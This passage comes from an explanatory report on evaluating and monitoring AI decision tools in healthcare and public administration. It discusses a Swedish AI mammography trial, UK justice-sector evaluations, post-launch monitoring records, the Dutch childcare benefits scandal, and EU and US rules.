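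### Which outcomes to measure, and for how long

The institution should choose the main outcome before anyone sees results, and base it on the objective stated in the baseline. For a sepsis alert, it could be days alive and out of hospital. The institution should also measure whether decisions changed, for example by tracking the time until patients receive antibiotics. If patients do no better and treatment is no faster, staff are probably ignoring the tool or already knew what it told them. If treatment is faster but patients do no better, the tool may be flagging the wrong patients or the treatment may not help them. The institution should also measure harm to others, such as patients without sepsis who receive antibiotics.

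The trial should last long enough for the tool's novelty to wear off, since Kentucky's gain in releases had more than halved within five years. It also has to last until the outcome can occur. If the institution plans to retrain the model, the trial should ideally include one round of retraining, because the institution will be using the retrained model.

### A Swedish trial of radiologists working with AI

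A good recent example of testing a tool and its users together is a breast screening trial in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading or AI-supported reading. The software determined whether one or two radiologists would read each scan and marked suspicious areas for them. The trial therefore compared two ways of organising the work, and its result may not apply to a clinic that used the same software to replace one of its readers in every case.

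The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, meaning cancers diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. This rate is a much better test than the number of cancers found at screening, because a tool can increase that number by finding tumours that would never have caused harm. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval was 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more.

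The trial tested whether AI-supported reading was acceptably close to the standard, not whether it was better. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers. The top of the confidence interval, 18%, was just inside that limit, so they could conclude that the AI-supported method was "non-inferior", but not that it reduced interval cancers (p = 0.41). ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless says that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. A health service that bought the software for that reason would be relying on a difference that could easily be due to chance.

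The 20% limit is a value judgement. At the standard method's rate, it allows up to about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women in exchange for much less reading by radiologists. ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that earlier results from the trial showed a 44% reduction in screen-reading work and a 29% increase in cancers detected. A country with long waiting lists and few radiologists might accept this trade-off more readily than one with plenty of radiologists. A baseline should record who chose the limit.

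Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was clearly better with AI, at 80.5% compared with 73.8% without it (p = 0.031), and 98.5% of women without cancer got the all-clear in both groups. But sensitivity can also rise because a tool finds tumours that would never have caused harm. Suppose screening finds 250 cancers and another 90 appear later, which makes sensitivity 74%. If a tool then finds 80 more of these harmless tumours, sensitivity rises to 79% while the same 90 women still get a later diagnosis. In the Swedish trial, the improvement was in invasive cancers and not in the earliest, non-invasive kind, which makes harmless tumours a less likely explanation but doesn't rule them out. Fewer of the interval cancers in the AI group were invasive (75 compared with 89), but the researchers reported this difference only descriptively.

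These results make a good case for adopting the method to save radiologists' time. They also offer hope, but not proof, that it prevents advanced cancers. The trial does not show whether fewer women will die, or whether radiologists' skills will hold up after years of reading with AI. The last women joined in December 2022, but the results on interval cancers did not appear until January 2026. A health service that had stopped evaluating when the workload results came out in 2023 would have known how much time it was saving but not whether more women were getting cancer between screenings.

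### Speed before fairness in British justice

Few institutions have evidence nearly this good. The Nuffield Foundation, a British charity, commissioned a review of AI in administrative, civil and family justice. *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026) found 45 tools in use or development in the UK. Of these, 38 had no published evaluation, though one of the 38 was undergoing a randomised trial. Among the 27 tools already in use, 22 had no published evaluation. Some may have been evaluated privately, but the public cannot check those evaluations.

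Researchers measured speed and performance far more often than the effects on people. Of the 48 UK studies in the review, 31 focused mainly on efficiency and effectiveness, and six focused mainly on the experiences and outcomes of people with legal problems. No study followed people whose cases went through an AI-assisted process. The Home Office, for example, evaluated tools that summarise asylum interviews and search policy documents. About 9% of outputs were inaccurate, but the pilot was too small to show whether errors affected some groups more than others.

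Most evidence on perceived fairness comes from people imagining a case. In the largest UK experiment, Joe Tomlinson and colleagues asked a representative sample of the public to read about a tribunal that hears benefit appeals. When a judge read the documents unaided, 57.9% agreed that the process ensured fairness, compared with 21.7% when AI summarised the documents for the judge. In a second scenario, using AI to record and summarise the hearing lowered the figure from 23.3% to 14.5%.

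The fall in both experiments is good evidence that many people dislike the idea, but its size is less informative because even the descriptions without AI received very different ratings in the two experiments. Sargeant also describes a survey of 2,246 people in Kenya that found no significant difference in perceived legitimacy between decisions informed by a human law clerk and those informed by an AI one. Someone who has waited a year for a hearing might welcome an AI summary that brings it forward, or might resent it more than any survey respondent did. A tribunal could find out by randomly choosing which hearings use AI summaries and asking the people involved about the process before they learn the result, since winning or losing would affect their answers.

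### What to record after launch

Staff, managers and applicants keep adapting after a trial ends. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, says that most AI tools in clinical use never get a systematic second evaluation. Suppliers rarely make up for this. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites research by Dolin and colleagues finding that only about 9% of the health-care AI approved by the US Food and Drug Administration came with a plan for monitoring it after release.

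An institution can build its monitoring record on the log of recommendations and overrides that it set up before launch. Each month, it should calculate how often staff looked at the tool's output and how often they departed from it, separately for each site and each affected group. It should list every change to a threshold, model version or standing instruction, with the date, the reason and who requested it. It should also list new uses of the tool, including informal ones, such as a manager using risk scores to plan staffing. It should then compare these entries with the outcomes named in the baseline.

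The most valuable check is a random sample of cases that staff decide without seeing the tool's output, while the tool still scores them in the background. This sample shows what outcomes would be without the tool this year, rather than what they were the year before launch. It also gives a fair measure of the tool's accuracy, because the score cannot have influenced what staff did in those cases. If a hospital handles 10,000 cases a year and withholds the output in 5% of them, the sample contains 500 cases. For an outcome that affects 10% of patients, the margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points, so a year's sample could reveal a large benefit or harm but not a small one.

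Withholding a tool that works may harm the patients in the sample. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, make this objection and propose a calculation to use instead. It corrects the share of alerts that appear to be right by adding back the harm that staff prevented:

corrected share = observed share + (fall in the overall rate of harm caused by the tool) / (share of patients flagged)

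In the earlier ward example, the model flagged half of the 200 patients. Of those flagged, 10% deteriorated, and early treatment prevented emergencies in another 30 patients, or 15% of all patients. The corrected share is 10% + 15% / 0.5 = 40%, which is how many of the flagged patients would have deteriorated without treatment.

The correction worked well in simulations, but it requires a sound estimate of how much the treatment helps, which often has to come from a trial anyway. It also assumes that the tool affects care only through its alerts, which is false if staff relax about unflagged patients. If the assumption holds, the rate of harm among those patients needs no correction, so a rise in that rate is a more trustworthy warning than a fall in the alerts' accuracy. A reasonable compromise is to keep a sample without the tool while its benefit is uncertain, then shrink the sample or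 switch to the correction once a trial has shown that the tool helps.

### Retune, retrain, restrict or withdraw

When something looks wrong, an institution can adjust the tool by changing a threshold or instruction, retrain it on new data or a new target, restrict who uses it and for what, or withdraw it. Different problems tend to produce different patterns in the records.

| Pattern in the record | Likely problem | Suitable action |
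|---|---|---|
| In the sample without the tool, the model still ranks cases well but its probabilities are all too high or too low | The overall rate of the outcome has changed | Retune |
| In the same sample, the model ranks cases worse than it used to | The inputs no longer predict the outcome as they did | Retrain, then test again with staff |
| Stored test cases produce different outputs | The supplier or a manager has changed the tool | Restore the old version or instructions |
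| Overrides rise sharply at one site or for one group | Staff disagree with the tool or treat groups differently | Read the reasons, then change the rule or restrict discretion |
| Staff almost never override the tool and accept planted errors | Automation bias | Restrict the tool to cases that staff can check properly |
| Cases bunch just above a cut-off and turn out worse than their scores predict | Gaming | Replace the inputs that people can fake, then retrain |
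| A threshold moves soon after a budget changes, or a new department starts using the scores | Repurposing | Restrict the tool to its approved use until a fresh review |
| Outcomes are no better than in the sample without the tool | The tool does not help in this institution | Fix the way staff use it and test once more, or withdraw it |

These patterns are starting points for an investigation. Overrides might rise because staff were the first to notice a real fault in the model, in which case forcing them to comply would make matters worse. Rerunning the stored cases first takes an afternoon and can rule out a change to the tool before anyone spends months retraining it.

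Retraining is the wrong response to repurposing or automation bias, and it can make matters worse when the tool has influenced its own data. It is still tempting because engineers can do it without asking anyone else to change. If managers find in the record that people are suffering serious harm, they should suspend the tool at once and look for the cause afterwards.

It helps to decide before the launch what would trigger each action, while nobody has a reputation to defend. *The Social Responsibility Stack* (Basir, 2025) proposes a limit on how far error rates may differ between groups. If the tool exceeds it, the system automatically escalates the problem or returns to an earlier version. This design has no evidence from the field, and automatic rules can misfire because error rates in small groups will sometimes cross a limit by chance. A sensible version would make the review automatic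 and leave the decision to a named person who did not buy the tool.

Withdrawing a tool also has risks. A tool that looks inaccurate may be working, as van Amsterdam and colleagues warn, and staff may have lost the habits they relied on before. A hospital that is unsure can first switch the tool off in a few randomly chosen wards, which makes the withdrawal another trial. If the tool has already caused harm, somebody also has to find the people it affected and correct their cases.

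### Warnings that did not stop the Dutch tax authority

In 2013, the Dutch tax authority began using a risk model to choose which childcare benefit claims its staff should check. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring claims by hand, but the system did not show them why a score was high. If they found a mistake, the authority often demanded the whole year's benefit back, even over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. Many families ended up owing tens of thousands of euros.

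In March 2017, one of the authority's own legal advisers, Sandra Palmen, wrote that it had treated a group of parents unlawfully and should compensate them. Managers disregarded her advice. That August, the National Ombudsman published a critical report on the same cases and also called for compensation. Parents appealed to the courts, but the country's highest administrative court upheld the harsh repayment rule until October 2019. In 2020, the authority stopped using the model, and the data-protection regulator found that its use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory. That December, a parliamentary inquiry called what had happened an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned in January 2021. By then, the policy had harmed tens of thousands of parents.

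The algorithm was only partly responsible for the scandal, though people often describe it as the cause. The 2017 warnings concerned a fraud investigation that officials themselves had started into the customers of one childminding agency. The model unfairly selected whom to check, but the repayment rule caused most of the financial damage. Even a perfectly accurate model would have sent parents who had made small mistakes into the same ruinous process. Although the benefit's stated objective was to help parents afford childcare, the authority's objective in practice had become recovering money.

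A monitoring record that covered only the model would have missed this, but one that also covered the institution could have included how much families had to repay, how serious their mistakes were and how many were foreign citizens. By 2017, though, the authority lacked someone with the power to halt the process more than it lacked information. Palmen could only advise, and the Ombudsman could only recommend. An institution should therefore give somebody outside the department that runs the tool the power to suspend both the tool and the decisions based on it. It could also make the tool's approval expire each year, so that managers who want to continue have to answer the warnings they have received.

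### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many tools used in courts, policing, public benefits, hiring and credit. Article 15 requires developers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and to deal with any feedback loops that remain. Article 72 requires developers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life.

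The institution that uses the system has its own duties under Article 26. It must monitor how the system works, keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it. If the institution has reason to think the system poses a serious risk, it must suspend use and tell the supplier and the regulator.

The clause on feedback loops in these rules does not clearly cover a model that stays fixed while its scores change how doctors treat people or where police patrol. The six-month minimum for keeping logs would also be far too short for a screening programme whose missed cancers can take two years to appear. An institution that wants to learn from its records will have to keep them longer, as far as privacy law allows.

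The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU agreed amendments in 2026 that delayed them. They apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as policing and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Systems already in use before the relevant date are largely exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must eventually make theirs comply.

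The closest US equivalent, Memorandum M-25-21, applies to federal agencies. The White House budget office issued it in April 2025 and gave agencies a year to introduce safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions with significant effects on people. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely impact, monitor it for harm and make sure people can oversee it. They must stop using any system that does not meet these requirements, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. The memorandum is stricter than the EU's approach in making stopping the default, but it does not bind county courts, state benefits offices or private hospitals.

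Any such duty also depends on officials recognising which of their systems it covers. LAist's *California admits using high-risk AI* (June 2026) reported that state officials had identified six high-risk systems in use, a year after reporting none. At least some of the six were already running when officials made the earlier report. Staff may not think of a tool they have used for years as AI, so an agency is less likely to miss such systems if it asks each department which of its decisions use a score, a ranking or a generated summary.
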